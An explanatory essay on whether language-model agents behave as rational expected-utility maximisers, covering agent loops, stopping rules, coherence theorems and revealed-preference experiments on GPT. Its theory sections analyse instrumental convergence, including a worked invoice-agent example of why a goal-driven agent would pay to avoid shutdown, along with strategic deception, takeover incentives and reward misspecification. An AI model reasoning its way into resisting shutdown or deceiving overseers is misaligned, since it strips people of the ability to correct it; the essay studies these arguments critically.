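# Do language-model agents behave as rational decision-makers? Evidence from experiments and deployment

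## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools, receive the results and choose its next step. The model itself only produces text. The software, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, memory, instructions and limits, and turns the text into actions such as searching the web, editing a file or making a payment. Companies sell these agents to book travel, write code and answer customers.

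Many arguments about AI risk picture an AI agent as a cold optimiser that weighs every cost and picks the best action. Decision theorists have an exact version of that picture, the idealised rational agent: a decision-maker with consistent preferences and beliefs that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. (Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes.) Whether language-model agents behave this way is an empirical question, and a slippery one, because the claim that they do packs together four smaller claims that can fail separately:

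- The agent's choices are consistent. They fit one stable set of preferences and beliefs, a property that goes by the name of coherence. An agent that prefers A to B does not switch to B because somebody reworded the question.
- Its beliefs are accurate. When it puts its chance of success at 70%, it succeeds about 70% of the time. An agent that regularly puts the chance higher than its record bears out is overconfident.
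- It counts costs. Money, time and harm to other people all make an action less attractive to it.
- No emotion or bias interferes. Fear, pride and attachment to past decisions have no pull on the choice.

Researchers already treat some of these separately. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) tests rational belief and rational action separately. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models make decisions about contracts for profit and state their own chance of success. The decisions were approximately rational given those stated chances, but decisions can meet that standard even when the stated chances are wrong. A model that believes it will succeed nine times in ten, when the true figure is two in ten, can choose with perfect consistency and still lose money on most of its contracts.

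A model's rationality can also differ between its beliefs and its preferences. *AI is only human*, by the investment writer Klement, summarises experiments by Bini and colleagues (2026) in which GPT, Claude and Gemini answered questions about statistics rationally almost every time but showed clear human-like biases on many questions about what they would prefer. Meta's Llama tended the opposite way on both kinds of question. Labelling a whole model "rational" or "irrational" would hide these differences.

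### Who makes the claim and who denies it

The claim that AI agents are rational comes partly from vendors. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, note that Amazon's cloud division advertises AI agents as "rational agents" that will reduce costs and inform decisions. Their article opens with the definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, in which a rational agent selects the action that it expects to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and its prior knowledge. The designer decides what the performance measure includes. If it omits electricity costs, for example, an agent that is rational in this sense will ignore them.

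*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) sets out an economic argument for the claim. Developers build AI systems to achieve objectives with the actions and information available, and economics models people the same way, so standard economic models ought to describe AI agents well. The paper also warns that the methods used to build these systems can make their behaviour depart from the theory. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) relies on AI agents being rational to test whether human bias explains why traders avoid markets that tie up their money for a long time. It argues that bias cannot be the explanation if rational agents avoid these markets too and return when they are paid interest. But the same paper cites a 2025 finding that language models in dynamic market experiments showed limits to their rationality similar to those of human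 participants, which weakens the test because its design assumes rational agents.

The belief is common outside the field too. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026) calls AI "the ultimate agent of game theory". BlueSky Education's press release *People act more rationally when interacting with AI, new research finds* describes an experiment in which a partner proposed to keep 90 cents of a dollar and give the participant 10. If the participant refused, both got nothing. Participants who thought the partner was an AI accepted significantly more often. The researchers suggest that they may have been adjusting to a counterpart they took to be highly logical. *Human Trust of AI Agents* (2026), by the security writer Schneier, reproduces the abstract of another experiment, whose subjects expected language-model opponents to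 reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. Both experiments measure what people expect of AI without testing whether those expectations are right.

Illingworth (2026) rejects the claim outright in *AI Agents Do Not Play Games. You Do*. He describes an agent as "a function executor with access to tools" that has no preferences, reputation or fear of getting things wrong. Game theory assumes that every player has something at stake, so he argues that its predictions fail when one player has nothing to lose. He cites a Stanford test in which an agent tasked with buying an iPhone for $500 agreed to pay $900 but bore none of the extra cost itself.

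Others doubt the claim for different reasons. *The Rationality of the Language Machines*, a post by the author of the book *The Irrational Decision*, argues that mathematical rationality requires unambiguous terms, which natural language never supplies. The post concedes that coding agents feel more rational than chatbots because they can run their work, check for errors and optimise. The Czech magazine Ekonom describes the original expectation that a model should choose better than people do because it has no emotions, ego or regrets about past decisions. It then reports that experiments contradicted this expectation, with the models behaving more like a slightly confused person at the end of a long day.

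The expectation in Ekonom is that nothing will distort an agent's judgement, because the agent feels nothing. Illingworth's denial starts from the same premise but infers that nothing will restrain the agent.

A model can have preferences without feelings, because decision theory defines a preference as a pattern in choices. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* computed a utility function for each model from its decisions, and every function rose with profit. A lack of emotions also doesn't show that nothing interferes with a model's decisions. In a headline from April 2026, Illingworth himself reports that Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, found 171 emotion-like patterns inside the model. By his summary, these patterns involve no feeling but still change its answers.

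Only Illingworth's point about costs holds up. An agent that overpays by $400 doesn't worry about the boss as an employee would, so something else has to make the overpayment matter to it. Whether anything does depends on how the agent runs.

### The agent loop

Suppose a company sets an agent to match incoming invoices to purchase orders. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The scaffold assembles the context, which is all the text that the model will read: standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the task.
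2. The model produces output. This may include some written reasoning, and it includes a tool call, for example a request to search the order database for a supplier's name.
3. The scaffold recognises the tool call and runs the search.
4. The scaffold adds the result, say "no match", to the context.
5. The scaffold sends the longer context back to the model, which produces the next output.

The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call. It also ends if the run reaches a limit the scaffold enforces (on steps, time, text or money), if something crashes, or if a person interrupts it.

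No step in this loop requires computing an expected utility, though the model may write out such a calculation, and training may have made its outputs resemble the results of one. The loop also has no built-in way to track spending. The company pays for every model call and search, but the charges go to an account that isn't shown to the model.

A cost can therefore affect the agent's decision in only three ways. The instructions can state it ("each search costs $3; do not spend more than $40 on an invoice"). The scaffold can add it to the context by printing a running total after each step. Or training can have given the agent a disposition to treat certain actions as expensive or harmful. A spending cap in the scaffold ends the run when the money is gone, but it doesn't make the agent weigh costs.

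Some measurements support the instruction route. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tested 13 models that read both images and text on requests that were dangerous because of a hidden hazard, which the models often missed. Adding a written safety policy for the relevant category of hazard typically cut the failure rate by at least 20%, and by 64.8% for InternVL-3.5-38B. The much smaller Gemma-3-12B failed only 2.9% of the time with the policy. These tests scored answers rather than an agent's actions, but they show that an instruction can make a model take account of a harm it would otherwise neglect.

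Illingworth gives an example of what happens when no route is open, from 2011, well before language-model agents. Two pricing programs on Amazon were selling the same biology textbook. One set its price at 1.27 times its competitor's, and the other at 0.998 times. Each full round of updates therefore raised the prices by about 27%, and the book eventually reached $23,698,655.93, plus shipping. Both programs were entirely consistent, but neither had a maximum price. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026), a technology-law scholar draws the general lesson that people who do not specify the limits of software should not be surprised when it pursues every option towards its goal.

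That goes a little too far for language models. Their training text is full of information about what people find expensive, dangerous or rude, so an agent may leave a customer database alone even if no instruction mentions it. Training can teach an agent to take such things into account, but less dependably than an explicit price would, and errors in a loop can accumulate before anyone checks. In a March 2026 post, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the developer Mario Zechner's warning that a human cannot write 20,000 lines of bad code in a few hours, which limits the damage per day, but a group of agents has no such bottleneck (Willison, 2026). An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking with the journalist Evan Ratliff raises the related practical question of why autonomous agents need "triggers and stop conditions" to behave.

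Consequence-blindness means acting without giving weight to losses or harms that the agent could have foreseen from the information available to it. An agent that never had the relevant information is ignorant rather than consequence-blind. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for the safety of answers. It labels each request for whether the wording sounds risky and for whether fulfilling it would do real damage. A model shows consequence-blindness when these labels disagree and it refuses a harmless request that sounds alarming or helps with a dangerous one that sounds innocent. Both definitions describe a failure to consider what an action will lead to, but the broader one also covers lost money, time and data.

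### Expected utility and bounded rationality

Written out, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and *u*(*o*) is its value to the agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising some such sum, and the coherence arguments of AI safety build on results of this kind. The value need not equal the money. An agent that takes a certain $15 over an even chance of $40 gives up $5 on average, but it may simply be averse to risk, and it can do so consistently.

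Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, objected in the 1950s that no real decision-maker could do this calculation. People and firms lack the information, time and computing power to list every outcome and attach a probability to it. Instead, they use shortcuts and often settle for the first option that is good enough, which Simon called bounded rationality. For example, a buyer might decide the most they will pay and accept the first offer below that price.

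Later researchers included the limits on computation in the problem itself. In the 1990s, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian looked for the program that performs best on a given machine, and the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have since studied human shortcuts as ways of making the best use of limited computation. On this view, an agent should keep thinking only while doing so is likely to improve its decision enough to justify the extra computation. The idea applies well to language-model agents, whose owners pay for the text they generate. An agent that tries three times and then asks a clerk may be acting sensibly even if it falls short of the ideal. A departure from full optimisation is therefore weak evidence of irrationality by itself, and it is more useful to ask whether the shortcut makes the outcome much worse.

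### When to give up on an invoice

The agent that cannot match an invoice needs a stopping rule, the condition under which it gives up instead of trying again. Each try costs $3 and a match is worth $40. Nobody knows how likely a try is to succeed, so we assume that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, and that the true rate stays the same from try to try.

If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A run of failures therefore counts against high values of *p* in exactly that proportion, and the average of *p* under the new weights is

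∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The chance that the next try works is one half before any failure, one third after one, and one twelfth after ten.

Another try is then worth 40/(*n* + 2) − 3 dollars. After 11 failures, this is 40/13 − 3, a gain of about 8 cents. After 12, it is 40/14 − 3, a loss of about 14 cents, so the agent should stop. Looking further ahead would not change this, because each new failure would make the next try worth less.

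This is a good policy. It finds a match 12 times in 13 and costs $9.31 on average. In the remaining case, the agent has spent $36 on 12 failures. Those failures are evidence about *p*, but the $36 is not part of the rule because it is a sunk cost, money that no later choice can recover.

Suppose the agent instead treated a match as worth $40 plus everything spent so far. It would compare (40 + 3*n*)/(*n* + 2) with 3, and because the first is larger for every *n*, it would never stop. This is escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. Experiments are needed to show whether models do this.

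The rule has four inputs: the chance of success, the value of success, the resources each attempt uses, and whether the agent has a way to stop. An error in any one of them is enough to keep the agent going too long.

| Input | The error | When the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | It keeps its estimate at one half | Never: every try looks like $20 for $3 |
| Value of success | It takes $40 for $400 | After 132 failures and $396 |
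| Cost of a try | It takes $3 for 30 cents | After 132 failures and $396 |
| Cost of a try | It counts the cost as zero | Never: any chance at all looks worth taking |
| Way to stop | Its instructions forbid giving up | When a limit, a crash or a person ends the run |

The agent's alternative to trying again deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a better alternative changes when the agent should stop. Suppose the agent can hand the invoice to a clerk who will certainly match it for $10. Success then gains the agent only $10 more than handing the invoice over, so another try is worth 10/(*n* + 2) − 3, and the agent should give up after two failures.

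Real tries may also be much more alike than the example allows. An agent that repeats a search in an unchanged database will get the same answer, so it should stop long before the twelfth try.

An observer sees the same 200 retries whichever input is wrong. An experimenter can tell the cases apart by changing one thing at a time and seeing which change ends the retries. The experimenter could ask the agent to estimate its chance of success after every failure, show the price of each try in the context, or add a tool that passes the invoice to a clerk.

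## Theory: why safety arguments treat an AI system as a rational agent

Many safety arguments assume that capable AI systems will end up choosing as though they had calculated whether each action was worth taking, even though nothing in an agent's loop makes it calculate, for example, whether a twelfth search for an invoice is worth $3. The assumption rests on a theorem about consistent preferences and on a separate argument that agents with inconsistent preferences lose money needlessly.

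### The axioms and what they prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent likes the first at least as much as the second, or the second at least as much as the first. If both hold, it is indifferent.
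- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for any Z and any probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1. The chance of getting Z instead makes no difference to how it ranks X and Y.

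The theorem is that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if its preferences are those of an agent maximising the expected value of some utility function.

An agent's utilities can be derived from its preferences. If the invoice agent prefers a correct match to passing the invoice to a clerk, and prefers either to paying a fraudster, we can assign the correct match a utility of 1 and the fraudulent payment a utility of 0. We then offer the agent a choice between passing the invoice to the clerk for certain and a gamble that yields a correct match with probability *p* and a payment to the fraudster otherwise. The agent takes the gamble when *p* is close enough to 1, chooses the clerk when *p* is close enough to 0, and is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 0.95, passing the invoice to the clerk has a utility of 0.95. Independence lets us use the same utility for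 that outcome inside any larger gamble. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility changes no choice.

People break these axioms fairly reliably. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, adapts a famous example, the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. With the utility of nothing at 0, the first preference requires

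*u*($1m) > 0.9 × *u*($5m),

and the second requires 0.45 × *u*($5m) > 0.5 × *u*($1m), which is the same as

0.9 × *u*($5m) > *u*($1m).

The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin flip, so the two preferences together violate independence. No utility function can represent both.

### How inconsistency costs money

The usual argument for why an agent should avoid breaking an axiom is the money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive to the agent but together leave it worse off. An agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. If it starts with A, it will pay $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. It then has A again and $3 less than it started with.

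| Offer | What the agent then holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| C for A and $1 | C | $1 |
| B for C and $1 | B | $2 |
| A for B and $1 | A | $3 |

The agent is back where it began, $3 poorer, and will accept the first offer again. A hundred rounds cost it $300. Decision theorists call such behaviour a dominated strategy, because refusing every trade is better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. No utilities fit these preferences, since *u*(A) would have to be greater than itself.

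Someone with circular preferences can lose money even when nobody is exploiting them. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which somebody who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland wastes a lot of money on taxis.

Yudkowsky also builds a money pump for the Allais preferences. A switch selects between the certain $1 million and the 90% chance of $5 million, and a coin flip decides whether the player gets to play. Before the flip, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the player gets to play, they now prefer the certain $1 million and pay another penny to move the switch back.

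His hospital example is closer to the decisions companies give to agents. An administrator who cares only about the number of lives saved can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he buys the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved more people for less money. If his purchases leave no way to do this, they must roughly fit a consistent price per life, even if he never thinks of one. The fit may not be exact because budgets run out and some options are too large to afford.

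### From consistent choices to power

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, turned this into a prediction about machines. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. Such systems would try to improve themselves, and in doing so would clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and try to approximate rational economic behaviour. His reason was that a system whose choices cannot be described as maximising expected utility has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources and get nothing in return.

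Yudkowsky's version relies on optimisation in general. A strong enough process of improvement, whether carried out by the system or its developers, should remove plainly self-defeating behaviour. He concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but he thinks a machine much more intelligent than people might still look coherent to them because they could not spot its remaining mistakes.

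Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will" gives a reason to think coherent agents could be dangerous. Its instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The proposed aims include survival, resources, information, better reasoning and protecting the agent's current goals from change (Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). Bostrom pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, roughly that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, even one more ambitious than matching invoices.

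Suppose such an agent expects to match 10,000 more invoices and learns of a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off today. Removing that chance gains it 1,000 matches on average. If it values only matching invoices, it should be willing to give up almost 1,000 matches' worth of time or money to stay on. To have this incentive, it needs to care about future invoices, but it doesn't need to fear death or dislike its owner. An agent that valued only the invoice in front of it would have little reason to resist a shutdown scheduled for the evening.

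The full argument therefore has three steps: capable systems avoid dominated strategies, systems that avoid dominated strategies maximise expected utility, and expected-utility maximisers with long-term goals seek resources and resist shutdown. Critics have disputed each step.

### Does coherence exclude anything?

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the second link has no content, because any history of behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to that exact history and 0 to every other. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence therefore doesn't logically require behaviour that anyone would recognise as pursuing a goal.

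Even the agent in the money pump could be rational. It may value the experience of trading from A to C to B and back enough to pay $3 for it.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's reasoning technically sound but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. One way to restore the connection is to let utility depend only on what the agent ends up with, not on how it got there. Paying $3 to finish with A is then a mistake again.

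This reply works, but it adds an assumption that no theorem provides, that the system has preferences about outcomes in the world and has them for long enough to matter. Shah's point also makes language models harder to test, because a model that chooses $15 today and the gamble tomorrow is inconsistent only if the experimenter has good reason to treat the two choices as the same.

### Agents that do not rank everything

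Thornley objects that the theorems don't prove what AI safety writers have said they prove. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility. It doesn't show whether an agent that violates an axiom will lose anything. The same is true of Leonard Savage's later theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences.

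Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only beliefs. For example, Yudkowsky describes somebody who gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70%. This person would trade one apple for a bet that returns 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because they value the bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They lose 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands. The example shows how probabilities should add up, but not whether the person's preferences are complete. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument for expected utility, concerns dominated strategies, but Thornley points out that it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

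Completeness matters most here, because an agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. Suppose it must choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. The paper represents incomplete preferences with a family of utility functions instead of one, so there is no longer a single number by which to compare every action.

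An agent with a gap seems open to a money pump. It holds the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet it has lost a dollar. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. The agent can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one.

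The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, which relies on the principle that only the options an agent can still reach should affect whether a choice is rational. By that principle, the invoice agent should ignore the $36 it has already spent. Thornley's policy breaks the principle because it depends on options the agent has already rejected. Unlike escalation of commitment, it doesn't lead the agent to choose a worse option because of its past choices, since it only decides between options that the agent doesn't rank. The policy does require memory, and a language-model agent whose scaffold deletes older text from the context might have no record of ever having had the dollar.

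Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms all presuppose completeness, so the damage spreads if completeness fails.

Commenters on Thornley's post replied that a theorem deriving a useful property from plausible principles should be called a "coherence theorem", regardless of what its author says about dominated strategies. One commenter found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. They also noted that a system could violate the axioms in one trivial situation that never arises and still be extremely dangerous.

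Thornley is right about the content of the theorems, but the commenter's last point limits what follows from this, because an agent with a few gaps in its preferences may act like an optimiser almost everywhere. The gaps would matter much more if they covered the dangerous choices, such as whether to stay switched on, and designers might want to put them there. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safety depends on allowing incomplete preferences. It criticises the data developers use to align models, because the people supplying the data must always pick one of two answers and cannot call the two incomparable. Such forced choices can make a fully rational person look boundedly rational, and the same could happen to a model in a choice experiment.

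### What training rewards

Even if coherence is useful, some process has to produce it. Developers train language models to predict text, then reward them for answers and task results that pass some test. The pressure to remove an inconsistency depends on how often it reduces the model's reward, and by how much.

Suppose a circular preference costs the invoice agent $3 once in every 10,000 tasks, an average of 0.03 cents per task. Raising its success rate by one percentage point on invoices worth $40 would gain an average of 40 cents per task, over 1,000 times as much. Training that rewards profit would therefore strongly favor improving the success rate and could leave the circular preference in place for a long time.

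Tarsney doubts that optimisation will remove every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that an expected-utility model may not obviously suit artificial agents. But an agent trading against people who search for its mistakes would meet money pumps far more often than once in 10,000 tasks, and a system that inspects its own reasoning, as Omohundro imagined, might find circular preferences that had never harmed it. Agents will most likely be strongly coherent where training or competition penalises inconsistency, and weakly coherent elsewhere. Their coherence in practice has to be measured. *Utility Engineering* (2025), for example, counts preferences as coherent if they are complete and transitive.

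Training can also produce a consistent agent with the wrong goal. Thorstad describes a system that earned reward for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to cut down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and caused deforestation when it did the same in new surroundings.

### Would agents seek power by default?

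Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals, the second is that many intelligent agents would pursue power, and the third is that many would pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad, for example, could use more money but would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The risk argument depends on the third claim, which is much stronger than the second.

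Benson-Tilsen and Soares built an early mathematical model of instrumental convergence in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, the best policy tends to be one that keeps options open.

A simplified case shows where the result comes from. Suppose an agent must settle permanently in one of ten states. It stays on in nine of them and is shut down in the tenth. If every preference ranking of the ten states is equally likely, shutdown ranks first for 10% of agents, and the other 90% avoid it.

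Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move among them but can never leave. With 90 such states against the nine outside, the same counting argument implies that 91% of agents would choose Dreamland. If that is correct, developers can easily fix the problem by adding such states. If it seems absurd, because a sensible agent would regard all of Dreamland as much the same as shutdown, then counting states was a poor guide to the original choice too. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, and the number of bad values it could have had is little evidence that training would produce one of them.

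Tarsney defends part of the thesis. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, which he calls "undeniably a substantive assumption", and draws its utility function at random without favouring any outcome. He defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. If one path offers every lottery that another offers and more, such an agent is more likely than not to take it. If the path expands the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent takes it with probability 1. Survival usually counts as a gain in power because a surviving agent can either act or do nothing, while a destroyed agent can no longer act.

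Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. For such choices, Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can predict what a random agent will do. With four outcomes, his construction gives the agent two paths. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest.

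| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the other wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We therefore can't tell which path offers the power an agent would want without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because nearly every maximiser would find that attractive. It predicts much less in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

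Thorstad also asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the old picture of a machine that takes one badly worded instruction literally. It is weak evidence about whether models would seek power, however, because GPT-4o only had to describe what it would do. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about, and neither he nor Thorstad claims to have shown that the chance is low.

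### Which arguments need a rational agent

The strong form of instrumental convergence assumes the most rationality, because an agent that tries to gain control over people must keep roughly the same goal for months, plan around opposition and judge whether the attempt is worth the risk. In a weaker form, which assumes far less, an agent may take extra computing power or work around an interruption merely because that helps it finish its current task.

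Strategic deception means misleading people to protect a goal. Thorstad observes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans. Hiding such a goal for long takes great consistency. An agent with a 99% chance of staying consistent in each check has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 independent checks. By contrast, lying once about whether a test passed requires no long-term plan.

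The reassuring argument that people can control an AI system through incentives also assumes a rational agent. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the likelihood of AI aggression depends on how the expected utility of cooperation compares with that of conflict. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an agent, a failed one 0 and cooperation 20. The agent should attack only if its chance of success exceeds 20%. If people raise the value of cooperation to 50, that threshold rises to 50%. But an overconfident agent that puts its chance at 60%, when the true figure is 5%, would attack in both cases. An agent that ignores what it could lose by attacking may not respond to the offer at all.

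A system can cause an accident through carelessness if it is able to act and overlooks some harm. The tree-cutting system, for example, was not trying to take power from anyone. This risk grows as agents become worse at foreseeing harm, and deterrence becomes less reliable for the same reason. An agent that falls far short of the rational ideal may therefore be less capable of conspiring against people but more dangerous when doing ordinary work.

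| Argument | Consistent preferences | Long-term goals | Planning skill | Sensitivity to cost | If agents are far from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | Yes, at least roughly | Yes for lasting power; no for resources to finish one task | High for lasting power | Needed to judge when seeking power pays | The weak form survives; the strong form loses much of its support |
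| Strategic deception | For as long as the deception lasts | Yes for hiding a goal; no for a single lie | High for hiding a goal; low for a single lie | Needed to avoid detection | Short deceptions survive; long ones become harder to sustain |
| Control through incentives | Yes | Only as far ahead as the reward or penalty | Enough to foresee the reward or penalty | Essential, along with accurate beliefs about success | Fails if agents ignore costs or badly overrate their chances |
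| Accidents by careless agents | No | No | Little | No; its absence is the danger | Survives and grows stronger |

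## Choice experiments: do models choose consistently?

Researchers can't observe an agent's preferences directly, so they infer them from its choices. Economists have long done the same with shoppers and call the method revealed preference. *Testing consumer theory*, an experiment with charity donors, defines a purchase as revealing a preference for the chosen bundle of goods over any other bundle that would have cost no more. The method suits language models because it doesn't require access to the chooser's reasoning.

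### An inconsistency in two purchases

Suppose an agent buys coffee and tea for an office on two days, and the prices change overnight.

| Price of coffee and tea | What the agent buys | What it pays | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $2 | 2 coffee, 4 tea | $10 | $8 |
| $2 and $1 | 4 coffee, 2 tea | $10 | $8 |

On the first day the agent bought the tea-heavy bundle when it could have had the coffee-heavy one and $2 in change, so its purchase reveals a preference for the tea-heavy bundle. Its purchase on the second day reveals the opposite preference. No fixed utility function that rises with the amount of coffee and tea can produce both purchases. The agent also paid $20 for two bundles that would have cost $16 if it had swapped the days on which it bought them.

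Contradictions can also run through a chain of three or more purchases, like the circular preferences behind a money pump. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules these out too. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* describes GARP as requiring that if a chain of purchases reveals A to be at least as good as B, the shopper never buys B when A would have been cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have generated them.

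One inconsistent choice among dozens is enough to fail GARP, so researchers also measure how serious the violations are. To calculate Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), they shrink every budget by the same fraction until the contradiction disappears. In the coffee example, that happens when each $10 budget falls to $8, because the other bundle then no longer looks cheaper, and the index is 0.8. *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023) interprets this as the shopper maximising her preferences as if she had only 80% of her income. A perfectly consistent shopper has an index of 1.

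### GPT passes the test

The best-known test of this kind on a language model is *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. Chen, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT divide budgets in four areas: risk, rewards at different times, sharing with other people, and food. They collected 100 sets of GPT's choices in each area and ran a human experiment for comparison.

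| Area | GPT runs with no violation, out of 100 | GPT's average CCEI | People's average CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Time | 89 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Sharing | 81 | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| Food | 92 | 0.999 | 0.963 |

An agent that spends its whole budget on coffee at any price would also score high, because its choices never contradict each other. Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether GPT bought less of a good as its relative price rose. It did, and more reliably than people. The coefficient measuring this response averaged between −0.95 and −0.99 for GPT, depending on the area, and between −0.67 and −0.83 for people.

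However, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes this result as highly sensitive to variations in the prompt. A model can therefore satisfy GARP under one wording and still have different preferences under another.

*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that purchases can satisfy GARP, and so count as consistent, even when the buyer could clearly have saved money. Suppose coffee and tea each cost $1 today and $2 tomorrow. An agent buys two of each today for $4 and four of each tomorrow for $16. Tomorrow's purchase reveals a preference for the bigger bundle, and today's doesn't contradict it, because the bigger bundle would have cost $8 and the agent spent only $4. Yet the agent paid $20 in total for goods that would have cost $16 if it had bought the bigger bundle today and the smaller one tomorrow. It wasted $4, the same amount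 as the inconsistent agent. GARP allows this because the buyer may have had a reason to want more tomorrow, such as a party.

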